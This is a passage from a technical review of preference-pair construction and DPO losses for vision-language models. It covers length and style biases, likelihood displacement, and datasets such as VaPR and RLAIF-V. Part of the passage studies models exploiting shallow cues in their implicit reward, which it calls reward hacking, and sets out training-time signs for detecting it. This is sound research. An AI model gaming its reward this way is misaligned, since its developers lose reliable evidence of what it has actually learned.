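The paper apparently mislabels one of the rows for $\beta=0.3$ as 0.5. In another of its tests, the score at $\beta=0.3$ was 87.9% instead of 93.4%, so differences of a few points mean little. That variation is far too small to explain the difference at 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the gradient. They argue that when the two answers differ too much, the bracketed difference dominates and the weight can no longer keep training stable. In their plots, the gradient makes large jumps without rewriting and changes much more smoothly with it. They don't explain why a smaller $\beta$ makes the collapse worse. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference in log-probability, so a margin of 2 requires a difference of 2 at $\beta=1$ but 20 at $\beta=0.1$. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities therefore has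 to change by a factor of about 7 in the first case and about 485 million in the second.

Such a large change is especially risky when the rejected answers are the model's own raw text. Making them very improbable also makes the model's ordinary way of writing improbable. DPO does not determine where that probability goes, since the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. It can go to text found in neither answer, including endless repetitions. This is a likely explanation, though the experiment did not test it.

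A high $\beta$ largely prevented the repetition even without rewriting, but it also keeps the model close to its starting point. In a separate test, hallucinated sentences were least common at $\beta=0.6$ (51.4%, compared with 57.2% at 0.3 and 56.7% at 1.0).

The training settings may have worsened the collapse on raw corrections. For MiniGPT-4, Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and updated the model after every pair. For LLaVA-1.5, they used $2\times10^{-6}$ and batches of 16. Wadhawan and colleagues, who trained newer models, found that even $10^{-5}$ made a model forget what it had learned before. The rewriting also produced three versions of each text, so the raw and rewritten training sets may have differed in variety as well as in style.

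Having the same author rewrite both sides does not by itself balance their length or tone. In the skiing example, the raw description has 82 words and the corrected one 67. After rewriting, the three rejected versions have 83, 90 and 97 words, and the three chosen ones have 38, 40 and 49. The gap in length grew, and only the rejected versions contain flourishes such as "joyfully descend". This is one example, and the average gap in the finished dataset is much smaller.

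After training on the rewritten data, MiniGPT-4 hallucinated in 44.4% of its sentences, down from 47.3%. The comparison between training with and without rewriting measured only repetition. It shows that matching the styles prevented a breakdown, but not how much a style difference too mild to break the model interferes with learning from the image.

### Text-only models that learned to write longer answers

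Length is easier to study than style because it is a single number. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a text-only model with 2.8 billion parameters on two human-labelled datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. In both, people slightly preferred longer texts. In the conversations, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

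A length difference of 5% to 8% between the chosen and rejected answers led the model, after DPO, to write answers that were on average twice as long as those in the data. The answers were longer still when $\beta$ was smaller and the model could move further from its starting point. A developer who looked only at the signed length gap would have had little warning of this increase.

On the conversations, the model's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first epoch. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked there, although with further training the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from the reference model. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate rose steadily over both epochs and ended higher than without the penalty, with answers about half as long.

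These results fit the gradient argument well, since the model seems to have learned length first and little else until the penalty stopped it from relying on length. But GPT-4 itself tends to favour long answers, so the gains that led to the early peak may have been in length alone. The same preference makes the improvement with the penalty more convincing, because the model won more comparisons even though its answers were shorter.

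Park and colleagues also looked for the cause in the implicit reward. The reward hardly depended on length for answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation for answers the trained model had written. They conclude that the model exploits its own reward outside the range of the training data.

Part of this correlation would arise even if training had not made the model favor longer answers. When the trained model writes its own text, each token adds to the implicit reward, on average, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and reference models. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so longer answers tend to have higher rewards. The doubling of answer length is therefore stronger evidence of a learned length bias than the correlation.

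#### What later work confirmed and corrected

Lu and colleagues found the same growth in a larger model. Tulu 2, with 13 billion parameters, averaged 262 tokens per answer before DPO and 372 afterwards, and its answers grew over three epochs of training. But the answers of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, stayed at about 420 tokens with the same method and data, so DPO on data that favors long answers does not always produce longer answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's answer length was more stable because Meta had already put the model through extensive preference training.

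Earlier work mostly blamed the data for length bias. Lu and colleagues add that the loss itself depends on length, because a longer answer contributes more terms to the margin. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen answer that is longer than the rejected one, which gives that pair more influence on training. This is only partly right. A longer chosen answer does add terms to the gradient, but a larger margin $m$ reduces the pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$. The margin starts at zero for answers of any length, so the net effect depends on how far training has gone.

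*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance, which suggests that some of the added length served no purpose.

Correcting for length does not remove the other shortcuts. Curci and colleagues used a loss that corrected for length in their single-pairing experiments, yet DPO worked poorly. A poor match between the questions and the trained models was not the cause, because the problem remained when they repeated the test with OLMo 2 1B, the model for which the original dataset was designed. Training on the original answers, which came from many models, raised its average score by 4.8 percentage points, while training on the single pairings lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

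### When the rejected answer is longer

Most of this evidence comes from data in which the chosen answers tend to be longer. In POVID, HA-DPO and CSR, the rejected answer is more often the longer one. The same loss should then favour short answers, but the two cases are not exactly symmetric.

Suppose that training changes the log-probability of every token in both answers by the same small amount $\delta$. The margin becomes

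$$m=\beta\,\delta\,(T_w-T_l)$$

If the chosen answer is longer, the margin grows when $\delta$ is positive, which makes every token in both answers more likely. If the rejected answer is longer, the margin grows when $\delta$ is negative. With 8 tokens in the chosen answer, 18 in the rejected one and $\beta=0.1$, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.1 raises the margin to 0.1, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. Lowering the probability of a text, unlike raising it, also leaves open what the model should write.

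Lu and colleagues tested both cases on UltraFeedback, a text-only dataset with AI-generated labels. They drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained Tulu 2 on each. They then trained on the same pairs with a modified loss that uses the same number of tokens from each answer, sampling them at random from the longer one. The table shows the scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, along with the average over five tests.

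| Training | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2 | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| DPO, chosen answer always longer | 37.9 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| DPO, chosen answer always shorter | 6.0 | 34.5 | 40.6 |
| Equal token counts, chosen answer always shorter | 33.9 | 41.7 | 49.7 |

DPO did severe damage when the rejected answer was always longer. The same pairs did almost no harm once both answers contributed equally many tokens to the loss, so the pairs alone cannot fully explain the damage. Training on them still brought no improvement, as the average only returned to its level before training. In this subset, the changed loss drops tokens only from the rejected answers, so the recovery is consistent with the idea that the collapse came from lowering the probability of rejected answers too much.

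Vision-language models have not shown a collapse of this size. Wadhawan and colleagues trained four models on POVID, and no score on their ten tests changed by more than four points. The UltraFeedback subset was more extreme, since the rejected answer was longer in every pair, not just most. Low learning rates and short training may also have prevented a similar collapse in the vision-language models.

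The trained models don't always write less, either. CSR's rejected answers are usually the longer ones, yet its larger model wrote longer captions after training. DPO turned a slight preference for long answers into very long answers, but it remains uncertain whether it turns a preference for short answers into very short ones in vision-language models. Training twice on the same images and errors, with the longer answer chosen in one run and rejected in the other, would test this.

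### Reward accuracy on POVID, SIMA-style pairs and VaPR

Wadhawan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how these datasets affect training. They used the same settings to train LLaVA-1.5 7B separately on 17,000 pairs from POVID, 10,000 pairs from VaPR, and pairs they made by applying SIMA's procedure to the questions in the VaPR subset.

Reward accuracy on POVID soon reached 1, meaning the model had learned to favour the chosen answer in every pair. On VaPR it rose gradually and stayed below 1. On the SIMA-style pairs it stayed near 50%, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption describes it as improving gradually.

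The paper gives the training length as 50,000 steps. At its batch size of 32, that would be 160 passes through VaPR's 10,000 pairs, enough for a model to memorise many of them. The figure more likely refers to 50,000 examples, which would be five passes through VaPR and about three through POVID. In that case, the model reached perfect accuracy on POVID even though training repeated each POVID pair fewer times than each VaPR pair.

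#### The gap in the reference model

To explain the curves, Wadhawan and colleagues write the margin as

$$m=\beta\,(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one in the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference in the reference model. They found that $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was larger for POVID than for VaPR. The chosen answers were about equally likely in both, so POVID's rejected answers were less likely. They attribute this to differences in style and length, and see the rapid rise to 1 as a sign that the model was learning those differences.

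The gap in the reference model cannot drive early learning by itself. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so pairs with gaps of 30 and 5 begin with the same loss and weight. The gap is also a constant, so it drops out of the gradient.

A large gap may still be indirectly connected to fast learning. Rejected answers can have a low probability because they contain surprising words, and the log-probability of such words responds strongly to training, as the factor $1-p$ shows. A large gap can therefore accompany fast learning without causing it. Length also accounts for some of the gap, because each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability. Comparing the average log-probability per token would separate the effect of surprising words from the effect of length.

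#### The SIMA-style pairs

For these pairs, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was close to zero on average. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that the reference model then no longer restrains training, which makes the model overconfident about superficial differences. But the reference model restrains training in the same way whatever the value of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, since the margin always measures the change from the start of training. Individual pairs can also have large positive and negative gaps that average out to near zero. If the model had become confident about superficial differences that recur across the data, its reward accuracy should have risen above 50%.

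The duplicates and the critic's mistakes offer a simpler explanation. In 20% of the pairs the two answers are identical, so the margin is always zero and the pair never counts as correct under the usual definition. Reward accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80%, and an overall accuracy of 50% means the model was right on 62.5% of the remaining pairs. If LLaVA-1.5 often picked the wrong answer as critic, the model had little to learn from those pairs either. A flat curve like this is more likely to reflect a weak training signal than a harmful shortcut.

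#### Style or easy errors

Learning from length and style would explain the fast saturation on POVID, but so would errors that are easy to recognise. In one of POVID's corrupted captions, two men in a small boat are watching television. In one of VaPR's pairs, people hold umbrellas against "the pouring rain" in the chosen answer and "the light drizzle" in the rejected one. Even if both pairs matched perfectly in length and style, a model could learn to reject the television caption much sooner than the drizzle answer.

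The text-only reward model was almost always right on POVID, so the image is unnecessary for telling POVID's chosen and rejected responses apart. The model may have relied on style, but it could also have relied on implausible content, such as a television in a boat. VaPR's curve rises more slowly, but its pairs differ from POVID's in both style and difficulty, so either could be the reason. Wrong labels can also keep a curve below 1. In a check of 500 VaPR pairs, people accepted 97% as proper hard negatives, so a few pairs may have had no clear winner.

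Separating the two explanations requires a dataset that varies style and difficulty independently. The chosen answer "There are four planes visible in the image" could be paired with the following rejected answers.

| Error | Same wording as the chosen answer | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to notice | "There are six planes visible in the image." | "Six planes can be seen in the image." |
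| Easy to notice | "There are four elephants visible in the image." | "Four elephants can be seen in the image." |

All four have eight words, so length does not affect the comparison. A developer would build four datasets from the same images, one for each cell, and train a fresh copy of the model on each. Reward accuracy should rise quickly in both right-column datasets if wording causes the fast saturation, and in both bottom-row datasets if easy errors cause it. A fifth dataset, with a correct but reworded answer on the rejected side, would show how high reward accuracy can go when the pairs contain no errors.

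Wadhawan and colleagues did not run this control. Their explanation for POVID is plausible because length and label are strongly linked in the dataset, but the curves alone do not establish it.

### Signs to watch during training

Reward accuracy shows that a model has learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones, but not how. Curci and colleagues therefore call it reward hacking when accuracy and margin rise without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Running full benchmarks throughout training takes a lot of compute, but several lighter measurements can give an earlier warning. They work best on pairs and questions held out of the training data, since a model can also reach high accuracy by memorising pairs.

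Developers should take the first measurements early, because in the experiments on conversations the answers had doubled in length long before the end of the first epoch. Each sign can also have a harmless cause, so developers should read the answers before stopping a run.

| Sign | What may be going wrong | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy soon comes close to 100% | An easy cue gives the label away | The errors are obvious |
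| Reward accuracy is much higher when the chosen answer is the shorter one, or the longer one | The model is relying on length | One group of pairs is harder |
| The chosen answers become less likely while the margin grows | Training mainly suppresses text | The two answers share most of their words |
| The model's answers to a fixed set of questions keep getting longer or shorter | The model has learned a preferred length | The answers have gained useful detail or lost invented detail |
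| The share of different four-word sequences in its answers falls | The model is starting to repeat itself | Longer answers naturally reuse phrases |
| The gradient jumps from step to step | The two sides of the pairs are too unlike each other | The learning rate is too high or the batches are too small |
| The margin hardly changes when a different image replaces the right one | The model is judging the text alone | The question does not depend on the image |

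## Building pairs that differ only in content

Developers can deal with length and style cues before training by building pairs in which these cues do not predict the label. RLAIF-V and VaPR, the two datasets with the smallest signed length gaps in the audit, do this in different ways. For RLAIF-V, one model writes both answers under the same conditions, and a filter then balances their lengths. For VaPR, a language model takes a trusted answer and changes only the words that make it correct.

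### Sampling both answers from one model

Yu and colleagues built RLAIF-V's pairs in four steps.

1. One model answers the same question about the same image several times. The decoding settings stay fixed, and only the random seed changes.
2. A judge model counts the wrong claims in each answer.
3. Any two answers with different counts form a pair, and the one with fewer wrong claims becomes the chosen answer. To save training time, Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per question, which lowered performance only slightly.
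4. They drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, so that the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word.

Both answers come from the same probability distribution, so they are interchangeable until the judge scores them, and the writing model's habits cannot predict the label. This is not true of SIMA's pairs, which combine a greedy answer with a sampled one. The judge can still introduce a bias, because traits that tend to go with fewer wrong claims, such as brevity or vague wording, become more common among the chosen answers. The filter in step 4 corrects this only for length.

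The filter also corrects only the average length difference. Suppose the chosen answer is 5 words shorter in 60% of pairs and 7.5 words longer in the other 40%. The average difference is zero, yet always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. In RLAIF-V the problem is small, since the same rule is right in about 55% of pairs. A stricter filter would match every pair whose chosen answer is ten words shorter with one whose chosen answer is ten words longer, and do the same for every other length difference. Length differences would then not help predict which answer was chosen, but the developer would lose more pairs.

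Yu and colleagues repeat the whole procedure four times, with 4,000 questions per round, and the newly trained model writes the answers for the next round. This gives at most 32,000 pairs before the length filter.

#### What the ablation compared

To test the sampling step, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on three versions of the pairs, all using questions from RLHF-V, the dataset in which people corrected models' answers. The table shows how often the trained models invented an object in detailed descriptions on Object HalBench, and how accurately they answered the yes-or-no questions in AMBER, another hallucination benchmark.

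| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Descriptions with an invented object | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own samples | LLaVA's own samples | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human corrections | LLaVA's own samples | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| Human corrections | Other models' answers | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| No preference training | No preference training | 54.5% | 73.5% |

For the second row, which the paper labels as RLAIF-V without "deconfounding", the researchers replaced every chosen answer with a human correction. They did not sample the answers under varying conditions, as the label might suggest. Yu and colleagues report that the human answers were better and the labels more accurate, but the model learned less from them. On the yes-or-no questions, where a model cannot improve by writing less, it did no better than before training.

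Yu and colleagues suspect that the human answers introduced superficial patterns. Replacing the answers changed who wrote them, but it also changed how probable the chosen answers were for LLaVA and may have made their lengths less balanced. The experiment shows that mixing human and LLaVA answers worked badly, but not which of these differences was responsible. It does not test the length filter.

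The third row is also at a disadvantage because RLHF-V contains no answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B. Models differ in the mistakes they make, so many of RLHF-V's rejected answers may have shown errors that LLaVA rarely makes.

### Editing only the words that answer the question

VaPR builds its pairs from the 665,000 examples that LLaVA's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. Wadhawan and colleagues first removed examples without images. They also removed multiple-choice questions and requests for an object's coordinates, because these offer too little training signal. Questions about reading text were dropped because progress on them depends more on image resolution. About 270,000 examples remained.

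The questions were then sorted by keyword into ten types: objects, colour, size, background, counting, spatial relations, existence, general reasoning, captions, and "referential" questions that combine several tasks. "Many" marks a counting question and "where" a spatial one, so "How many people are in the image and where are they located?" goes into the referential group. Questions without a keyword are classed as object questions.

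The sorting matters because GPT-4o receives a different prompt for each type, to avoid the wordiness and unrelated changes that general instructions had caused. GPT-4o sees the question and the trusted answer but not the image, since Wadhawan and colleagues consider language models more reliable with text than vision-language models are with pictures. For counting questions, the prompt contains roughly these instructions:

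- Change every number in the answer so that the answer becomes wrong.
- Leave the other words alone, except where grammar or fluency requires a small change.
- Use numbers that are realistic for the objects in question.
- Avoid all numbers on the penalty list, whether as words or as digits.
- Return the new answer, followed by a list of the new numbers.

In the paper's example, the question is how many people are visible near a truck. The trusted answer gives four people, three in front of the truck and one in the background. With "two" and "seven" on the penalty list, the edited answer gives six people, five of them in front. GPT-4o changed only two of the 27 words and kept the sum consistent, so a reader cannot find the mistake by adding up the numbers.

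#### The penalty list

The penalty list stops GPT-4o from using the same substitute so often that the substitute alone reveals the label. Wadhawan and colleagues list the most common recent substitutes and update the list after every ten edits. If GPT-4o uses a forbidden word, it tries once more, and if it fails again, the example goes back into the pool. The paper gives the list's length as two in one place and ten in another. Only some types, including colour, counting and captions, needed a list, because edits to the others were varied enough.

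GPT-4o first lists the details in a caption, such as the colour of an aeroplane or the position of a truck. A random 50% to 75% of these details then go into a second prompt, which requests errors in only those details.

For yes-or-no questions, Wadhawan and colleagues selected equal numbers of examples with "Yes" and "No" as the correct answer. GPT-4o wrote the chosen and rejected responses as full sentences and reversed the answer in the rejected one. "Yes" is the chosen answer in half of these pairs, so the word alone does not predict which response is chosen.

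#### How well the editing works

The edits are small on average, at 6 words per pair, but some are longer. In one printed example, the edit changes a skier's poles from tucked under his arms to held parallel on either side, pointing outward from his body, and the answer grows from 15 to 25 words. Changing a position often requires a new description, not just the one new word needed to change a number.

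The dataset has 30,000 pairs and cost about $300 to generate, or one cent per pair. Three people checked each of 500 pairs drawn from all ten types, judging whether the rejected answer was a proper hard negative or too similar to the chosen one. They accepted 97% of the pairs, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.86. Some annotators had co-written the paper, which could have made the judgments more lenient. The annotators were also told to ignore length and wording, so the check shows that the errors are real but doesn't rule out other differences between the answers.

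Wadhawan and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the editor. Its edits were slightly larger than GPT-4o's, with an average length gap of 6 tokens and an edit distance of 10 words. It sometimes changed one detail but not another that depended on it. For example, it might change a bathroom to a kitchen but keep the bathtub, while GPT-4o would replace the bathtub with an oven. Because this happened mostly in captions and general reasoning, the researchers left out both categories, which reduced the set from 10,000 to 8,000 pairs.

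According to the paper, models trained on the open version reached 99% of the performance of models trained on GPT-4o's edits. That percentage overstates the benefit of the open version, because LLaVA-1.5 7B already reached 96% without any preference training (calculated from the average of ten benchmarks). By the same average, the open version produced about 70% of the improvement from GPT-4o's edits for LLaVA and 84% for Qwen2-VL 2B. Qwen2.5-VL 3B barely changed with either version, so its results don't help compare them.

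### When both answers become less likely

Making the two answers very similar removes style cues but creates another risk, usually called likelihood displacement, in which the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −12, and training moves them to −11 and −15. The gap has doubled, so the loss has fallen, but the chosen answer is only 37% as likely as before.

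The planes example shows why near-identical pairs are vulnerable. The chosen answer contains "four planes" and the rejected one "six planes". The words before the number cancel out. At the number itself, training makes "four" more likely and "six" less likely, as intended. The problem starts at the next word, where training raises the probability of "planes" after "four" and lowers it after "six". The network's internal state is almost the same in both cases, so the two changes act on nearly the same weights.

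Let $p_w$ be the probability of this next word in the chosen answer, $p_l$ its probability in the rejected answer, and $c$ the similarity of the two internal states, where 1 means identical. If only the network's last layer changes and the two states have equal magnitude, the effect of a small step on the word's score in the chosen answer is proportional to

$$(1-p_w)-c\,(1-p_l)$$

With $p_w=0.95$, $p_l=0.80$ and $c=0.9$, the result is $0.05-0.18=-0.13$. Because it is negative, "planes" becomes less likely after "four", even though it is the correct continuation. If both probabilities are 0.95, the result is only $0.05-0.045=0.005$. An edit is therefore riskier when it makes the following words surprising. Long captions add to the risk because a single edit can affect dozens of shared words after it.

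This derivation shows that displacement can happen, but it doesn't establish that it happened with VaPR. DPO on VaPR improved most benchmark scores, which makes severe damage unlikely. Wadhawan and colleagues also used a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$. To rule out milder displacement, a developer would have to track the log-probability of the chosen answers, which DPO calculates anyway.

### Errors that are visible without the image

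Even careful edits can make one response less plausible than the other, as when VaPR changed black couches to orange ones, and a model can use that difference as a cue. Earlier tests of image–text matching had the same problem. Hsieh and colleagues created the SugarCrepe benchmark in 2023 to replace "hackable" tests, whose wrong captions were often so implausible that a model could reject them without the picture.

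Other edits in VaPR have the same weakness. One trusted answer describes a World War era aeroplane with a propeller, and the edited version gives it jet engines. A model can favour the propeller based on historical facts from its training, without using the image. Another pair changes the number of cubs with an adult bear from two to six, which is also less plausible whatever the image shows.

The correct answer is not always the more plausible one, however. In one pair, the trusted answer places a toilet in the woods, and the edited one places it in a bathroom. A model that relied on text alone would choose the wrong answer. Pairs like this are especially useful because a model can get them right only by using the image or memorising them.

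Across a dataset, the correct answer still tends to be the more common one, since pictures mostly show common things. Suppose the correct colour is white in 60% of pairs, black in 30% and turquoise in 10%, and the editor picks either of the other two colours with equal probability. The table lists the possible combinations.

| Colours in the pair | First colour correct | Second colour correct |
|---|---|---|
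| White and black | 30% of all pairs | 15% |
| White and turquoise | 30% | 5% |
| Black and turquoise | 15% | 5% |

A model that always picks the more common colour is right in 75% of pairs, although the answers differ by a single word. The penalty list may make this worse. It prevents one colour from becoming a cue, but it also pushes GPT-4o towards unusual colours. In one example from the dataset, an orange, blue and silver train becomes pink, turquoise and white.

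A better solution is to balance the pairs, as with the yes-or-no questions. For colours, a developer could select pairs so that white replaces black as often as black replaces white. This would remove the cue from the colour names, but not from their combination with objects, since a black couch is more plausible than an orange one. To find the remaining cues, the developer could train a text-only classifier on half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, and drop pairs until it picks the preferred response only about half the time.

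### Answers that the model would not write

Wang and colleagues object that the model in training might never make the errors GPT-4V inserts. The same objection applies to VaPR's edits, and that model didn't write VaPR's chosen answers either.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, give two theoretical reasons to prefer on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers. The first is that DPO reweights the reference model, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives will remain rare even after training. This argument is weaker than it seems, because any particular long answer is improbable, even one the model has just written. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of $2^{-100}$.

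The second argument concerns a single word. Suppose that the model gives "six" a probability of 60%, "several" 30% and "four" 10%, and that a trusted answer teaches it to write "four". Under the update formula of Yu, Xu and colleagues, a small step lowers the probability of the hallucinated "six" and slightly raises that of the acceptable "several". This contradicts their claim that the gap between the two cannot shrink and that the hallucination therefore stays dominant. The printed proof appears to contain a sign error. "Six" does stay ahead of "several" if the steps are small, but "four" can overtake both, which is the purpose of the training. The proof also covers only the imitation of a chosen word and ignores how DPO trains the model away from the rejected answer, so the case for on-policy data rests on experiments.

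#### Selecting clean answers with a classifier

Yu, Xu and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5 in two rounds. In the first, the chosen answers are reference answers from existing datasets and the rejected ones are LLaVA's own hallucinations. This round makes the model's answers considerably longer, which is its main purpose.

For the second round, the model answers each question five times. A classifier based on Qwen2-VL-7B then uses the reference answer to estimate the probability that each answer contains a hallucination. The researchers had trained this classifier on 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. If the classifier accepts or rejects all five answers, the researchers discard the question.

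Dropping these questions makes the chosen answers cleaner. RLAIF-V's method requires only that the chosen answer have fewer errors than the rejected one, so an answer with two errors can be chosen over one with three. DPO then makes those two errors more likely, along with the rest of the answer. When Yu, Xu and colleagues kept all questions, the training set nearly doubled, but 19.0% of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench included an invented object, compared with 13.7% when they dropped these questions.

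The full method, which also weights the pairs, lowered this share from 55.0% to 12.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.0% to 11.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The models also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, with the proportion falling from about 52% to between 48% and 49%.

#### Letting the model correct itself

As in HA-DPO, the chosen answers in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) are corrections, but the model being trained writes them. The method, AVES-DPO, first breaks a description by LLaVA-1.5 into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check whether each object is in the picture, and two Qwen3-VL models check the attributes, the relations and any object on which the detectors disagree. A verdict counts only if both models in a pair agree.

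LLaVA then rewrites its description to remove the errors and add details it left out. The new text goes through the same checks. If they find another error, LLaVA tries again, up to three times for the smaller model and five for the larger one. The final version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

To see how natural these corrections are for LLaVA, Lim and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token before and after correction on 200 descriptions. GPT-4V's corrections were clearly less probable than the originals, while LLaVA's own corrections were about as probable as the originals.

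Training on 5,200 such pairs lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on 4,600 pairs lowered it from 50.4% to 11.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. But coverage on AMBER, the share of objects in the image that the model mentions, also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8% for the smaller model and from 51.3% to 40.4% for the larger one, so part of the improvement probably comes from saying less.

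The larger model's score on MME, the general test, also fell, from 1528 to 1364. Its score for reading text dropped from 132.5 to 72.5. Lim and colleagues think that the larger model became too cautious to use its general knowledge. The smaller model's MME score rose from 1456 to 1491, so self-correction does not always lower MME scores.

Self-corrected pairs are also less well matched than RLAIF-V's. One model writes both answers, but it always writes the chosen one from a correction prompt and the rejected one from an ordinary request. If the correction prompt leads to a different tone or length, that difference will predict the label. The procedure doesn't balance lengths.

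#### Does it matter whose answers they are?

Both papers include a direct test. Yu, Xu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in the second round with reference answers and left the rejected ones unchanged. With these mixed pairs, 24.3% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 13.7% with the original pairs, and the model sometimes started to repeat itself. The mixed pairs still halved the share, which had been 48.7% after the first round.

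Lim and colleagues trained a second model on 5,200 corrections by GPT-4V. It still invented objects in 38.4% of its descriptions, compared with 12.2% for the model that learned from its own corrections. This comparison is less controlled because LLaVA's corrections had to pass the checks, while the paper describes no such requirement for GPT-4V's. GPT-4V itself also invented objects in 29.0% of its descriptions on the same benchmark.

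These tests agree with RLAIF-V's ablation, but in all three the researchers replaced only the chosen answers, so the chosen and rejected answers had different writers. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned less because the chosen answers were unfamiliar or because the difference in style revealed which answer was preferred. VaPR's pairs avoid the second problem because the edited answer keeps most of the original wording.

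A result from Yu and colleagues' work on RLAIF-V suggests that the style difference matters a great deal. They trained four other models, including LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, on pairs in which OmniLMM had written both answers. Hallucinations fell in those models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Answers from a different model can evidently be useful when that model wrote both answers in each pair. Measuring how much is lost by using another model's pairs would require training LLaVA on equal numbers of its own pairs and OmniLMM's, with the same questions and judge.

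VaPR's trusted answers are also useful mainly in preference pairs. When Wadhawan and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning, every benchmark score fell for all six models they trained.

### Choosing a method

How often the model already answers correctly is a good guide to the choice. If it is right with probability $p$ and answers a question $n$ times, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

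$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

for independent samples. With five samples, this gives a usable pair for 94% of questions that the model gets right half the time, but for only 23% of those it gets right one time in twenty and 5% of those it gets right one time in a hundred. Sampling is therefore efficient for skills that the model has but uses unreliably. For questions that it almost always gets wrong, editing still supplies a correct answer, although DPO may not be able to teach a skill that the model lacks altogether.

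Editing suits short factual questions, where one or two words decide whether the answer is right. It works less well for long descriptions, because a few changed words are a small part of the text and a wrong detail can contradict the rest. Wadhawan and colleagues found that captions and general reasoning contributed little to VaPR's benefit. For descriptions, sampling or self-correction is a better starting point, as long as the developer also tracks how many real objects the trained model mentions.

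The choice of method may depend on a developer's resources. VaPR's method needs no judge model and costs little, but it requires trusted answers, which developers in specialised fields such as medical imaging may not have. RLAIF-V's method works without trusted answers but needs a judge model and considerable computing time. AVES-DPO requires four checking models and discards descriptions that LLaVA cannot repair.

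Wadhawan and colleagues also propose combining sampling with editing, though this is still untested. A developer would sample answers from the model, select one that a method such as RLAIF-V's rates as correct, and have a language model change only the decisive words. If LLaVA correctly wrote "I can see four planes", the rejected answer would be "I can see six planes". The chosen answer would be the model's own, both answers would have the same style, and the developer would not need a reference answer. Likelihood displacement would still be a risk, and the developer would still have to check that the edits are plausible.

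## Changing the loss to withstand biased pairs

A developer who can't rebuild a biased dataset can still change what DPO learns from it. Some modified losses correct for the lengths of the two answers. Others reduce the influence of labels that are probably wrong, or reverse those labels. NaPO and CW-DPO have been tested on vision-language models, while the evidence for the other methods below comes from text-only models.

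### Correcting for length

After Park and colleagues saw DPO double the length of a text-only model's answers, they added a length term to the reward margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are again the two answers' lengths in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With a positive $\alpha$, a pair starts with a smaller loss and changes the model less if its chosen answer is the longer one, and changes the model more if its chosen answer is shorter. The correction therefore pushes the model towards short answers, which suits data where the chosen answers tend to be longer.

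In many image datasets the rejected answer is the longer one, so the same correction strengthens the bias. In the planes example, the correct answer has 8 words and the wrong one has 18. If each word is one token and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the added term is −0.5, and the pair's initial weight rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The model therefore learns faster from a pair it could get right just by preferring the shorter answer. With $\alpha=-0.05$, the weight falls to 0.38.

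A developer can estimate a suitable $\alpha$ from the data. Suppose the log-odds of one answer being chosen over another equal the difference in their quality plus $b$ times the difference in their lengths. The modified loss fits $m+\alpha(T_w-T_l)$ to these log-odds, so setting $\alpha=b$ leaves $m$ equal to the difference in quality. A logistic regression of the labels on the length differences gives an estimate of $b$, which is negative when shorter answers tend to win. The estimate also includes the effect of any real tendency of shorter answers to be more accurate, so the correction can be too large. One value of $\alpha$ may also not suit a whole dataset. In POVID, the chosen answer is shorter on average among short answers and longer on average among long ones, so $\alpha$ needs to be negative for the short answers and positive for the long ones.

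#### Equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' loss with equal token counts, called SamPO, has no sign to choose. It redraws the token positions at random in each training step and calculates the margin from those alone:

$$m_{\text{Sam}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\rho_t(y_l),\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(T_w,T_l)$$

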